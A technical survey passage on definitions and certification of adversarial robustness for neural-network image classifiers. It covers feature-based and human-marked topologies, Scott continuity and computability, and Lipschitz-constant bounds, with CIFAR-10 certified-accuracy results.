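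The sine-wave classifier is a counterexample. Suppose the only feature is again a number u between 0 and 1, the oracle answers "yes" above 0.5, and the classifier answers "yes" when its sine-wave score exceeds 0.9, which happens on 1,000 narrow intervals covering about a fifth of the inputs. The oracle and the classifier use the same feature and norm, so the classifier should be strong-robust, but every input is less than 0.001 from one that the classifier labels differently. With δ₂ = 0.1, the classifier gives different labels to about a third of the nearby pairs that share a correct label, because the chance that exactly one of the two inputs falls in a "yes" interval is about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The decision rule alone causes these failures, since the classifier uses the right feature.

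Open sets also don't determine scale. Multiplying a norm by a million leaves its open sets unchanged, but a ball of radius 0.1 in the original norm has radius 100,000 in the new one. The corollary does not distinguish between the two norms, even though any limit such as δ₂ has a different meaning in each.

### What an open region has to ignore

Despite the errors in these theorems, a topology based on features is still attractive, mainly because a continuous network can fail to have open regions in it. If a region is open under D₂ and contains an input x, it also contains some ball of positive radius around x. Any input with the same oracle features as x is at distance zero from x, so it belongs to that ball and has the same label. A region can therefore be open only if inputs with identical features share a label.

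This tests invariance, meaning that the label must not change when the image changes only in ways the oracle ignores. The 10,000-pixel classifier fails the test if people pay no attention to one corner pixel with weight +1. Take an image with a white corner and margin 0.5. Turning the corner black lowers the weighted sum by 1 and changes the answer to "no", although the two images are the same under D₂. The "yes" region is therefore not open under D₂. Hornischer's stop-sign argument no longer applies, because the score is continuous in the pixels but not under D₂.

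If D₂ is the l2 distance between the other pixels, "yes" is still robust at inputs with a margin above 1, where the corner pixel alone cannot change the answer. Reducing the corner's weight to one millionth would limit the failures to a very thin layer next to the boundary, but "yes" would still not be globally robust.

If every combination of pixel values is allowed and D₂ varies continuously with the pixels, a region is open under D₂ exactly when it is open in the usual sense and invariant, meaning that it never separates two images at D₂ distance zero. To see that these two conditions are enough, let x be an image in a region that meets them. The images outside the region form a closed and bounded set, so if there are any, one of them is nearest to x under D₂. Its distance from x cannot be zero, because the region would then contain it. The ball around x with this distance as its radius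 therefore lies inside the region.

The "yes" region of a continuous network is always open in the usual sense, so the network passes if and only if it ignores every difference that is zero under D₂. The size of the radius still doesn't matter. The sine-wave classifier passes even though its label changes 2,000 times between 0 and 1, because it uses only the oracle's feature u. A network fails if it puts a weight of even one millionth on a pixel that people ignore.

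The result also limits what learned perceptual distances can add to the open-neighbourhood definition. If one varies continuously with the pixels and is never zero between different images, it has the same open sets as l2, and every continuous network again passes the definition for "yes". Replacing l2 with LPIPS can therefore change the outcome only if LPIPS assigns distance zero to some pair of different images. With a fixed radius, however, the choice between l2 and LPIPS matters a great deal.

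A usable oracle distance must be positive for some changes that nobody can see. A pseudometric satisfies the triangle inequality, so if x is at distance zero from y, and y from z, then x is at distance zero from z. People cannot see a change of 1/255 in one colour value, and a chain of such changes connects any 8-bit image to any other. If every invisible change had distance zero, all images would be at distance zero from each other, and only constant classifiers would have open regions. For invisible changes with positive distance, openness only requires that some radius exists, however small.

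### Experiments with a pixel norm as the oracle

Nobody has a formula for the features people use, so in their experiments Wang and colleagues use the l-infinity norm on pixels in place of the oracle's distance. They compare the fast gradient sign method with random noise, which moves every colour value up or down by a fixed amount.

They also test their own method, Siamese training, which passes an image and a randomly altered copy through two copies of a network with the same weights and penalises any difference between the resulting features. The method aims to meet the condition in the corrected theorem, that inputs close together for the oracle are also close together for the network. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a VGG network, a standard convolutional design.

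| Change to each colour value, out of 255 | Ordinary network, random noise | Ordinary network, gradient attack | Siamese training, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.95% | 93.95% | 93.96% |
| 1 | 93.80% | 78.07% | 93.88% |
| 5 | 93.80% | 37.67% | 81.21% |
| 10 | 93.77% | 20.92% | 65.98% |

Random noise has almost no effect, while the attack is very effective on the ordinary network. This is consistent with a ball that is thin in only a few directions. It is also a reason not to define robustness by the share of random pairs that get the same label.

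The Siamese results are harder to interpret because the attack takes only one gradient step. At 8/255, the network keeps an accuracy of 73.21%. This is not comparable to the 73.71% of the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which was tested against AutoAttack, a much stronger attack. On MNIST, Siamese training made little difference. At a change of 10, it raised accuracy from 91.53% to 92.76%, while adversarial training raised it to 95.57%.

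Wang and colleagues also propose a score called ARC, the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, with an upper limit of δ₂. They state that a classifier reaches this limit if and only if it is strong-robust. But the ARC values they report equal the sum of the network's accuracies at the eleven attack sizes from 0 to 10. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the sum is 4.98 out of 11. A constant classifier is strong-robust, but its ARC calculated this way is only 1.1 on ten equally common classes. The reported values therefore measure accuracy under attack, not strong-robustness.

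These experiments show that training with random noise can make a network more resistant to one weak attack in a pixel norm. They do not test whether human features would give a better topology than pixels, because none of them measures which features people use.

### Regions that a person marks as robust

Pichler and Tagliaferri ask a person to supply some of the open sets instead of using a formula. For each label p, the person picks a set r(p) from v(p), the set of inputs that the classifier labels p. The inputs in r(p) should keep their label under small changes. For example, r(8) might contain the clearly written 8s, and v(8) might also contain some borderline ones.

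The open sets are the marked sets, all finite intersections of them, all unions of those intersections, the empty set and the whole space. This is the coarsest topology in which the marked sets are open, and the result is called a minimal robust model.

Other topologies also make the marked sets open. In the discrete topology every set is open, so every behaviour is robust wherever it occurs, whatever the person has marked. Pichler and Tagliaferri choose the coarsest such topology to avoid adding robustness that the marks don't require. They prove that if a combination of labels is robust at an input in this minimal model, it is also robust there in every other model that respects the marks. This holds because any topology containing the marked sets must also contain their finite intersections and the unions of those.

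Their example has eight images of handwritten digits, s₁ to s₈, and the person marks only s₁, s₂ and s₃ as clear 8s. The open sets are therefore the empty set, {s₁, s₂, s₃} and the set of all eight images. A behaviour is robust at an image if it occurs throughout an open set that contains the image.

| Behaviour | Images where it occurs | Images where it is robust |
|---|---|---|
| Label "8" | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅ | s₁, s₂, s₃ |
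| Label "7" | s₆, s₇, s₈ | none |
| Two clear circles | s₁, s₂, s₃ | s₁, s₂, s₃ |
| Straight line | s₁, s₂, s₆, s₈ | none |

The label "8" is not robust at s₄ or s₅, because the only open set containing either is the whole space, which includes the 7s. The straight line is not robust at s₁, because every open set containing s₁ also contains s₃, which has no straight line.

The connective "robustly implies", written ⇛, relates these behaviours:

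- 8 ⇛ two circles is true, because all three images that are robustly 8 have two clear circles. The ordinary implication fails at s₄ and s₅.
- 8 ⇛ straight line is false, because of s₃.
- 7 ⇛ straight line is false, because no image is robustly a 7.

If ⇛ did not require at least one robust case of the first behaviour, "7" would robustly imply everything, including two clear circles. The drawback of this requirement is that a true robust implication can become false when its first part becomes more specific, because the more specific behaviour may not be robust anywhere.

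When φ ⇛ ψ is true, ψ is robust wherever φ is, because the inputs where φ is robust form an open set on which ψ holds. This is why two circles are robust at s₁, s₂ and s₃ although nobody marked them. Pichler and Tagliaferri show that ⇛ can be expressed using □ and the operator "at every point", so it serves as shorthand for a useful pattern. They also give a complete set of axioms for topological spaces in general, but leave open which further principles hold for Rⁿ with its usual open sets.

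No pseudometric could produce the open sets in this example. Every open set that contains the borderline image s₄ also contains s₁, so a pseudometric would have to put them at distance zero. Every open set that contains s₁ would then have to contain s₄, but {s₁, s₂, s₃} is open and does not contain s₄. Marking regions can therefore express a one-sided relation, in which a borderline 8 counts as close to clear 8s but not the other way round.

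### A test of the network or a record of the marks

The vacuity argument does not apply to a minimal robust model, since the region of "8" in the example is not open. But "8" is robust at s₁, s₂ and s₃ because the person declared the set {s₁, s₂, s₃} open and the construction requires the network to label all its members "8", not because of anything the network does near those images.

Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to s₁ and the network labels the altered copy, s₉, "7". If nobody marks s₉, the set {s₁, s₂, s₃} is still open and "8" is still robust at s₁, so the attack goes undetected in the model even though s₉ looks the same as s₁.

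The person could also mark s₉ as a clear 8. The marked set would then contain an image that the network labels "7", which the construction does not allow, so someone would have to remove the mark or retrain the network. This does test the network, and the test would be very demanding if people marked every image that clearly shows an 8. But it only checks whether the network correctly labels clear cases, including altered ones, and that requires no topology.

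Inputs that belong to no marked set have the opposite problem. The only open set that contains such an input is the whole space, so a behaviour is robust there only if it occurs on every input. A fixed radius on a connected space likewise allows only constant behaviour.

The marks also affect behaviours they were not intended for. A network that detects straight lines may classify all eight images correctly, but its answer "straight line" is not robust at s₁ because s₁ and s₃ are both clear 8s and only s₁ has a straight line. As with the feature-based distances, robustness under the new open sets requires invariance, here to a difference that matters to the task. Marking s₁ and s₂ as clear examples of straight lines would solve the problem, but only by declaring the answer robust at those two images.

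For a negative answer to be robust, the person must also mark clear negative cases. In the example, no image is robustly "not 8", because neither {s₁, s₂, s₃} nor the whole space contains only 7s, so the Countermodels principle fails for an ordinary label. If the person also marked s₆ and s₈ as clear 7s, {s₆, s₈} would be open and both images would be robustly "not 8".

### Learning the marked regions

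A person cannot label every clear 8, so Pichler and Tagliaferri suggest training a classifier to generalize from labeled examples. The person labels some training images "robust 8" and the rest of the 8s "8". A classifier trained on both labels should learn a large region for all 8s and a smaller one inside it for the clear cases. The smaller region serves as r(8).

They propose this heuristic without testing it in an experiment. The construction requires the smaller region to lie inside the larger one, but training does not guarantee this. The smaller region is also a decision region of a trained classifier, so it may have adversarial examples of its own. An attacker might find a small change that moves a clear 8 out of it, or one that moves a 3 into it. In the second case, a set containing the altered 3 would count as open, and the label "8" would count as robust there.

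An experiment could check for both problems by training a classifier on the two kinds of label and attacking each region separately. People would need to judge the altered images, because the classifier might label an image "robust 8" when it is no longer a clear 8.

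## Robustness as Scott continuity of set-valued maps

Feature-based distances and marked regions change which inputs count as near each other. Another approach keeps the usual distances but replaces single inputs with sets. A camera measures each pixel with some error and a computer rounds the result, so the true input could be any point in a small set. We can calculate the set of all outputs the network could produce from these points. The calculation is robust if a slightly larger input set never makes the output set suddenly much larger. Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017) develop this idea in *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, and Zhou and colleagues apply it to neural networks in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*.

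Hybrid systems combine smooth change with sudden jumps. A bouncing ball's velocity, for example, changes smoothly in the air and jumps at each impact. To check that such a system is safe, an engineer calculates all the states it can reach from a set of initial states and looks for dangerous ones. Leaving out reachable states can hide a danger, while including some unreachable ones can only cause a false alarm.

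In one example from Moggi and colleagues, a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size until it reaches a limit M. It stays at 0 if it starts at exactly 0, but eventually reaches M if it starts at any positive value below M. The set of reachable states is therefore {0} for the initial set {0}, but [0, M] for the initial set [0, 0.000001]. This analysis is not robust, and no real device can guarantee a start at exactly 0. A robust analysis has to return [0, M] even for the initial set {0}.

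### Ordering sets by information

Zhou and colleagues work with non-empty compact sets, which in Rⁿ are the closed and bounded ones. They order these sets by reverse inclusion:

X ⊑ Y means Y ⊆ X.

For example, [0, 2] ⊑ [0, 1]. The smaller set is higher in the order because it gives more information about where the input lies. Sets with only one point are at the top.

This order determines a topology, named after the logician Dana Scott, in which each open set is a collection of compact sets. A collection U is Scott open if it meets two conditions:

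- If X belongs to U, so does every non-empty compact set inside X.
- If compact sets X₁ ⊇ X₂ ⊇ … shrink to a set in U, then some Xₖ already belongs to U.

The non-empty compact sets inside (0, 1) form a Scott-open collection, but those inside [0, 1] do not, because the intervals [−1/k, 1 + 1/k] shrink to [0, 1] although none lies inside it.

Moggi and colleagues also define the robust topology directly from perturbations. A collection U is robust open if, for every X in U, there is a δ > 0 such that U contains every compact set whose points are all less than δ from X. They prove that the robust topology equals the Scott topology if the underlying space is compact.

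Every Scott-open collection U is robust open. For any X in U, the sets of points at distance at most 1/k from X shrink to X as k grows, so one of them belongs to U, as does every compact set inside it. Conversely, if U is robust open and compact sets shrink to X, compactness ensures that they eventually lie within δ of X and so belong to U. *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification* (2026) continues this line of research with a method for embedding a space in a compact one.

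### Scores pass and labels fail

The reachability map A of a network N takes a set X of inputs to the smallest compact set that contains all their outputs. The map is robust if it is continuous in the robust topology. In terms of distances, for every input set X and every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that

if all points of Y are less than δ from X, then all points of A(Y) are less than ε from A(X).

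On compact spaces, a set-valued map A is robust exactly when it is Scott continuous, which means that whenever input sets shrink to X, their output sets shrink to A(X).

Suppose the inputs are the numbers from −2 to 2, the score of an input x is x², and the label is "yes" if the score is above 1. The table shows what happens as the input set shrinks to the single number 1.

| Input set | Set of scores | Set of labels |
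|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1.5] | [0.25, 2.25] | yes, no |
| [0.9, 1.1] | [0.81, 1.21] | yes, no |
| [0.99, 1.01] | [0.9801, 1.0201] | yes, no |
| {1} | {1} | no |

The sets of scores shrink to {1}, as Scott continuity requires. The sets of labels contain both answers until the last row, where "yes" disappears.

Every continuous score function on a compact set of inputs satisfies this definition. Such a function is uniformly continuous, so for every ε there is a δ such that any two inputs less than δ apart have scores less than ε apart. If each point of Y is less than δ from some point of X, then each score from Y is less than ε from some score from X. As with the open-neighbourhood definition, this argument does not depend on how the network was trained.

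Labels behave differently because Zhou and colleagues set the distance between any two different labels to 1. When ε is below 1, their definition therefore requires the label at a single input to stay the same within some distance δ of that input. This imposes the open-neighbourhood requirement on every label, and on a connected space only constant classifiers meet it.

### Both labels at the boundary

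Requiring the reachability map itself to be robust would rule out every useful classifier, so Zhou and colleagues replace the map with a robust approximation, which may return extra labels but never omits a possible one. Returning every label for every input set is robust but useless, so they look for the tightest robust approximation, the one that returns the smallest sets. They prove that it exists whenever the input space is compact. For an input set X, it returns the labels that the classifier assigns somewhere in every compact set whose interior contains X.

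In their example, the inputs run from −1 to 1, and the classifier labels an input c₁ if it is at most 0 and c₂ otherwise. The tightest robust approximation returns {c₁} for every input below 0, {c₂} for every input above 0, and {c₁, c₂} at 0. It also returns both labels for the input set [−1, 0], even though the classifier labels every number in that set c₁, because any set that contains [−1, 0] in its interior also contains positive numbers.

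For the 10,000-pixel classifier, this approximation returns both "yes" and "no" when w·x = ln 9. The original classifier's answer at exactly the threshold no longer matters. A chain of small steps from "yes" to "no" also leads to no contradiction, because the set of answers can change from {yes} to {yes, no} to {no}.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that every robust approximation of a non-constant classifier on the cube [−M, M]ⁿ returns more than one label at some input. The tightest one does so only on the decision boundary, which typically has zero volume but can be large in extreme cases. In the earlier example with small intervals around all the fractions, the tightest robust approximation returns both answers for at least 99% of the inputs.

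Nobody knows whether a program can compute the tightest approximation in general, so a developer may have to use a looser one, which returns several labels on a band of positive width. The classifiers of Leino and colleagues abstain on a similar band, but a set of labels can carry more information than an abstention. For example, with three classes, the answer {c₁, c₂} rules out c₃.

### Why verification needs this property

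Suppose a verifier has to prove that every image in a closed norm ball scores above 0.9, and the lowest score in the ball is 0.93. A computer may be unable to represent the ball exactly, but it can cover the ball with finitely many boxes whose corners have rational coordinates. As the boxes fit the ball more closely, Scott continuity ensures that the set of scores from the boxes shrinks to the set of scores from the ball. At some finite precision, the lowest score from the boxes is therefore above 0.9, and the proof succeeds. Without Scott continuity, greater precision might never help. In the growth example, every interval around 0 includes positive starting values, so the calculated set always extends to M.

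The guarantee does not cover a property that holds with no margin. If the verifier has to prove that all scores are at least 0.9 and the lowest is exactly 0.9, every approximation may include a slightly lower score. Scott continuity also does not determine how much precision a proof needs.

The verifier also has to approximate the scores. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an interval that contains it and rounds the endpoints outwards. The result always contains the true value but can be too wide. If x lies in [0, 1], interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] for x − x, because it treats the two copies of x as independent. Dividing [0, 1] into ten equal pieces narrows the result to [−0.1, 0.1], and smaller pieces bring it as close to 0 as desired. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an interval version of a network is Scott-continuous and exact on single inputs, it gives a robust reachability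 map, though not necessarily the tightest one.

Every continuous score passes, which is acceptable for this purpose because the definition concerns the calculation. Engineers need reliable calculations for badly trained networks too, since such calculations can reveal adversarial examples. For comparing networks, however, this is a defect. The badly behaved sine-wave score passes, and the classifier's tightest robust approximation returns a single label everywhere except at 2,000 points.

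### What a program can decide about a classifier

In a related approach, Crook, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, let a classifier output either a label or ⊥, which means "no information". An output of ⊥ means that the program never finishes, whereas the abstain label of Leino and colleagues is a message that the program prints. A linear classifier needs ⊥ on its boundary because no program can recognise from finitely many digits that a point lies there.

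Crook and colleagues then ask whether a program can check for adversarial examples. For an input x, a radius ε and a classifier f, their function locallyConstant has three possible results:

- 1, if f gives the same label to every input within ε of x, including those at exactly ε;
- 0, if some input less than ε from x gets a different label from x;
- ⊥ in the remaining cases, such as when f gives no answer on part of the ball but the rest of the ball has only one label.

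They prove that this function is computable if every closed ball is compact, as in Rⁿ. A program can run two searches at once. One tries to cover the ball with finitely many small regions on which it has confirmed the same label. If the label is constant on the ball, compactness ensures that such a cover exists. The other search looks for two inputs in the ball with different labels.

The 10,000-pixel image with margin 10 has an l2 radius of exactly 0.1. If the classifier gives no answer on its boundary, the program returns 1 for ε = 0.09 and 0 for ε = 0.11. For ε = 0.1 it runs forever, because the ball touches the boundary without crossing it.

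The robustness radius is also computable, provided that x has a label, some other input has a different label, and no shell around x consists entirely of inputs without labels. A program can thus calculate the image's radius to any accuracy, but it may be unable to decide whether the radius is greater than 0.1. If the program keeps returning 0.1 with smaller and smaller error bounds, the radius could still be slightly greater than 0.1.

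These results concern what is possible in principle. Crook and colleagues do not intend their procedures for practical use and make no claim about running time. They note that networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, allow definite yes-or-no answers, because a general method can decide statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison. That method is far too slow in practice, and it requires an exact description of the data, which measurements cannot provide. Extending it to sigmoid units appears to depend on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement about exponentials.

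Boche and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* because they start from the correct labels rather than from a computable classifier. If two classes come arbitrarily close to each other, no program can give the correct label at every input. A second program cannot reliably flag the errors either, because a program that always outputs "correct" or "incorrect" is itself a classifier with two labels, and on a connected space only constant classifiers are computable. Boche and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car cannot be guaranteed to ask for help in every case where computability limits its performance.

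This result is consistent with that of Crook and colleagues. Their program checks whether a given classifier's labels agree with each other near an input, and it may run forever, while the flag would have to compare each label with the truth and always stop. Boche and colleagues also prove that the difficulty disappears when the inputs are quantised, or restricted to separate values, as in 8-bit images. However, no program can round every exact real input to its quantised value, because it would again have to recognise inputs that lie exactly on a threshold.

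### Calculating the Lipschitz constant

Zhou and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to estimate how large a robust neighbourhood is. For each other class, they take the difference between the predicted class's score and that class's score. An upper bound on how fast these differences can change gives a radius within which no other class can score higher than the predicted one. Underestimating the Lipschitz constants can make the guaranteed radius too large.

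Their algorithm, lipDT, encloses the network's slopes in intervals. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 where its input is zero, so lipDT uses the whole interval [0, 1] there, much as the robust approximation of a classifier returns both labels at the boundary. The algorithm discards boxes of inputs that cannot contain the steepest slope and divides the rest into smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for differentiable networks and almost all ReLU networks, this can determine the Lipschitz constant to any accuracy.

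The first test used a random ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, on a region extending 10⁻⁷ in each direction around the point where both hidden units switch on or off. The table compares the estimates for the first output, with input changes measured in the l-infinity norm.

| Method | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Error |
|---|---|---|
| lipDT | 0.3227 | 0% |
| CLEVER | 0.2816 | −12.7% |
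| SeqLip | 0.2130 | −34.0% |
| ZLip, lipMIP and FastLip | 0.0411 | −87.3% |

The published weights help explain these numbers. Four linear pieces of the network meet at the chosen point. The Lipschitz constant is 0.3227 where only the first hidden unit is on, 0.2816 where only the second is on, 0.0411 where both are on, and 0 where neither is on. CLEVER, which estimates the constant statistically, returned the value for the piece where only the second unit is on. ZLip, lipMIP and FastLip returned the value for the piece where both are on. These three methods are mathematically sound, and Zhou and colleagues attribute their errors to floating-point rounding.

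The region was chosen to expose such errors, and all the methods except SeqLip eventually agreed with lipDT as the region grew. But CLEVER also failed in a less contrived test. Zhou and colleagues calculated the Lipschitz constant of a network with one input and 3,000 hidden units on the interval from −5 to 5 throughout training. After 251 passes through the training data, CLEVER's estimate jumped to about 127, while the true value, calculated with lipDT, was about 2.45.

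On a small MNIST network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, lipDT gave a Lipschitz constant of about 0.348 for a region extending 0.001 in each direction. ZLip, lipMIP and FastLip were too low by less than one part in ten million, and SeqLip was 93% too high. The C++ version of lipDT took 164 milliseconds, but only because Zhou and colleagues chose a region that did not have to be divided. Halving an n-dimensional box along every dimension produces 2ⁿ boxes, or 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. When lipDT has to divide boxes, it is practical only for networks with up to about ten inputs, although its running time grows almost linearly with the number of layers and the number of units per layer.

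## Lipschitz bounds and the size of the radius

The open-neighbourhood definition counts every "yes" answer from a continuous score as robust, however steep the score is. Requiring uniform or Lipschitz continuity, the two standard stronger conditions, would not rule out ordinary networks, which satisfy both whether or not they are trained well.

### Uniform and Lipschitz continuity

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the possible images form a closed and bounded set. By the Heine–Cantor theorem, every continuous function on such a set is uniformly continuous. To prove this for a score N, suppose N is continuous but not uniformly continuous. Then for some ε > 0 and every positive integer k, there are two images xₖ and yₖ less than 1/k apart whose scores differ by at least ε. Because the set is closed and bounded, a subsequence of the xₖ converges to an image a, and the matching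 yₖ also converge to a. By continuity, the scores of both then approach N(a), which contradicts the assumption that they always differ by at least ε.

Requiring uniform continuity therefore excludes no continuous network. But uniform continuity does give a single radius that works for all inputs with at least a given margin. If the threshold is 0.9, there is a δ > 0 such that the answer stays "yes" within δ of every image that scores 0.95 or more. The theorem gives no lower bound on δ, however, so δ may be arbitrarily small.

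ReLU networks are Lipschitz too. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds constants. In l2, the Lipschitz constant of this step is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) identify attention layers as the exception among standard layers, which otherwise have finite Lipschitz constants. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, multiplies parts of its input together, so its slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. If the inputs are restricted to a bounded set, the slope is bounded and the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant on that set.

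The sine-wave score with 1,000 "yes" intervals is also Lipschitz. Its slope never exceeds 1,000π, so its constant is about 3,142. Knowing the size of a network's Lipschitz constant can be useful, but knowing only that the constant is finite is not.

### The certified radius

Let g be the winning score minus the score of some other class, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of g for the chosen norm. For any change r to the input x,

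g(x + r) ≥ g(x) − K‖r‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖r‖ is less than g(x)/K, so the other class's score stays below the predicted class's score within that distance. The smallest such distance over all the other classes is a certified radius. For a binary classifier with a threshold, this radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. The true robustness radius may be larger, because the score may fall more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows.

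Many researchers use the Lipschitz constant L of the whole list of scores instead. In l2, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 times the change in the list, so the radius becomes

margin / (√2 L).

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, calculate their radii this way. Brau and colleagues give a version for every lp norm, in which the factor √2 becomes 2 for l-infinity and 1 for l1. (They include changes of exactly this length, but such a change can produce a tie, so the inequality should be strict.)

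The formula with L can give a much smaller radius than the formula with K. Suppose an input has two features u and v, and the scores of two classes are 100u + v and 100u − v. Both scores rise steeply with u, which gives L ≈ 141.4 and a factor √2 L of 200. But u cancels in the difference between the scores, which is 2v and has the constant K = 2. The radius from L is therefore 100 times smaller than the radius from K.

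In the 10,000-pixel example, the weighted sum has a Lipschitz constant of 100 in l2, so an image with margin 10 has a certified radius of 10/100 = 0.1. This is also its true radius, because a linear score can fall at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. If the same classifier is described by its sigmoid score, the margin is 0.999995 − 0.9, or about 0.1, and the constant is 25, so the certified radius is only 0.004. This radius is much too small because the constant is the sigmoid score's slope at its steepest point, while the score is almost flat at this image.

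For the sine-wave score, the margin is at most 0.1, so no certified radius exceeds 0.1/3,142, or about 0.00003. The true radius is never more than about 0.0001. This defect is visible in the certified radius but not under the open-neighbourhood definition.

### Why a small constant proves nothing

If we divide the weighted sum and its threshold by 100, every label stays the same. The Lipschitz constant falls from 100 to 1 and the margin from 10 to 0.1, so the certified radius is still 0.1/1 = 0.1. Rescaling a network this way reduces its Lipschitz constant without making the network more robust.

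A large margin also does not guarantee a large radius. Brau and colleagues compare two networks at one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 is certified to keep its label up to a distance of about 0.24.

Developers also often rescale the scores during ordinary training, dividing them by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. *LiST* (2026) makes explicit how the temperature affects the Lipschitz constant.

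Adding the requirement that the score be 1-Lipschitz to the open-neighbourhood definition does not exclude any more decision regions either. For any classifier with an open "yes" region and at least one "no" input, we can define a new score as each input's distance from the set of "no" inputs. This score is positive exactly on the "yes" region. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, because moving an input by some distance changes its distance from a fixed set by no more than that. For the sine-wave classifier, this score never exceeds about 0.0001.

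*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) concerns misconceptions about 1-Lipschitz networks. These networks can draw the same boundaries as any other Lipschitz network, since dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its labels. It would therefore be a misconception that they can draw only simple boundaries. The constraint does limit the margin. With two classes, a 1-Lipschitz score can exceed its threshold by at most the input's distance to the boundary.

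A network whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz may not be able to produce every 1-Lipschitz score. Plain stacks of such layers with ReLU units have trouble even with the absolute value function. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lets these networks approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. The proof covers only networks with a single output.

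### Bounds for deep networks

Lai and colleagues note that calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* states that even a good approximation is hard to compute for ReLU networks. Szegedy and colleagues used the product of the layers' constants, which is easy to calculate even for a large network. The values they found were very large, consistent with their discovery that tiny changes could alter the label.

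The product of the layers' spectral norms is often far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies feature u by 10 and feature v by 0.1, and the second multiplies u by 0.1 and v by 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. Together the two layers leave positive features unchanged, and the true constant is 1. A radius certified using the product would be 100 times smaller than one certified using the true constant. With five such pairs of layers in a row, the product would be 10¹⁰ and the true constant would still be 1.

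A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant can only bring the certified radius closer to the true one. If the decision boundary of an ordinary network passes very close to an image, the true radius is itself small, and the developer has to train the network differently to enlarge it.

Underestimating a Lipschitz constant produces false guarantees. The power method, a common way to find a spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant. Gram iteration avoids this error by approaching the norm from above. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues, in a formal study, found exploitable errors in the reference code for the networks of Leino and colleagues. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, although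 adversarial examples existed within that radius.

### Networks built with a constant of 1

The product of layer constants is no longer loose if every layer preserves lengths. An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input, does exactly this. A stack of orthogonal layers has a product of 1 and a true constant of 1. Brau and colleagues divide the methods for building such networks by where they impose the constraint:

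- In the loss. Parseval networks add a penalty that is zero only when a weight matrix is orthogonal. Training brings the matrices close to orthogonality but does not guarantee it.
- In the layer. The network stores free parameters and converts them into an orthogonal matrix. Lai and colleagues use I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is orthogonal for every V with independent columns. When V has a single column, this is a reflection in the plane perpendicular to it.
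- In the training step. The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, so the matrix stays orthogonal.

The ReLU activation function discards the negative part of the signal. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use an activation function that sorts values in pairs, which only rearranges them.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update orthogonal matrices directly and use no convolutions. They prove that a convolution applied to a single channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and reverse its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the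 rest unchanged.

Numerical error can invalidate the guarantee. Lai and colleagues warn that some layers meant to be orthogonal may have a Lipschitz constant above 1, because they truncate an infinite series. LipNeXt also truncates a series to save time, and corrects the accumulated error at the end of each epoch. It trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that its Lipschitz constant then depends on the accuracy of the whole calculation.

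Even when a network's Lipschitz constant is 1, training still has to produce large enough margins. Certifying an l2 radius of ε for a network with constant L requires a margin above √2 Lε. One common loss penalises every training image whose margin is below this value. Another adds an abstain label whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε, so the network abstains unless its top score exceeds the runner-up's by more than that amount.

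### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the fraction of test images that the network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, a probabilistic method, as the current leading methods for certifying robustness to l2 changes.

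LipNeXt achieves the highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz networks among the works discussed here. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 in l2. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large (2022) | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (Lai and colleagues) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
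| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers (Lai and colleagues) | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

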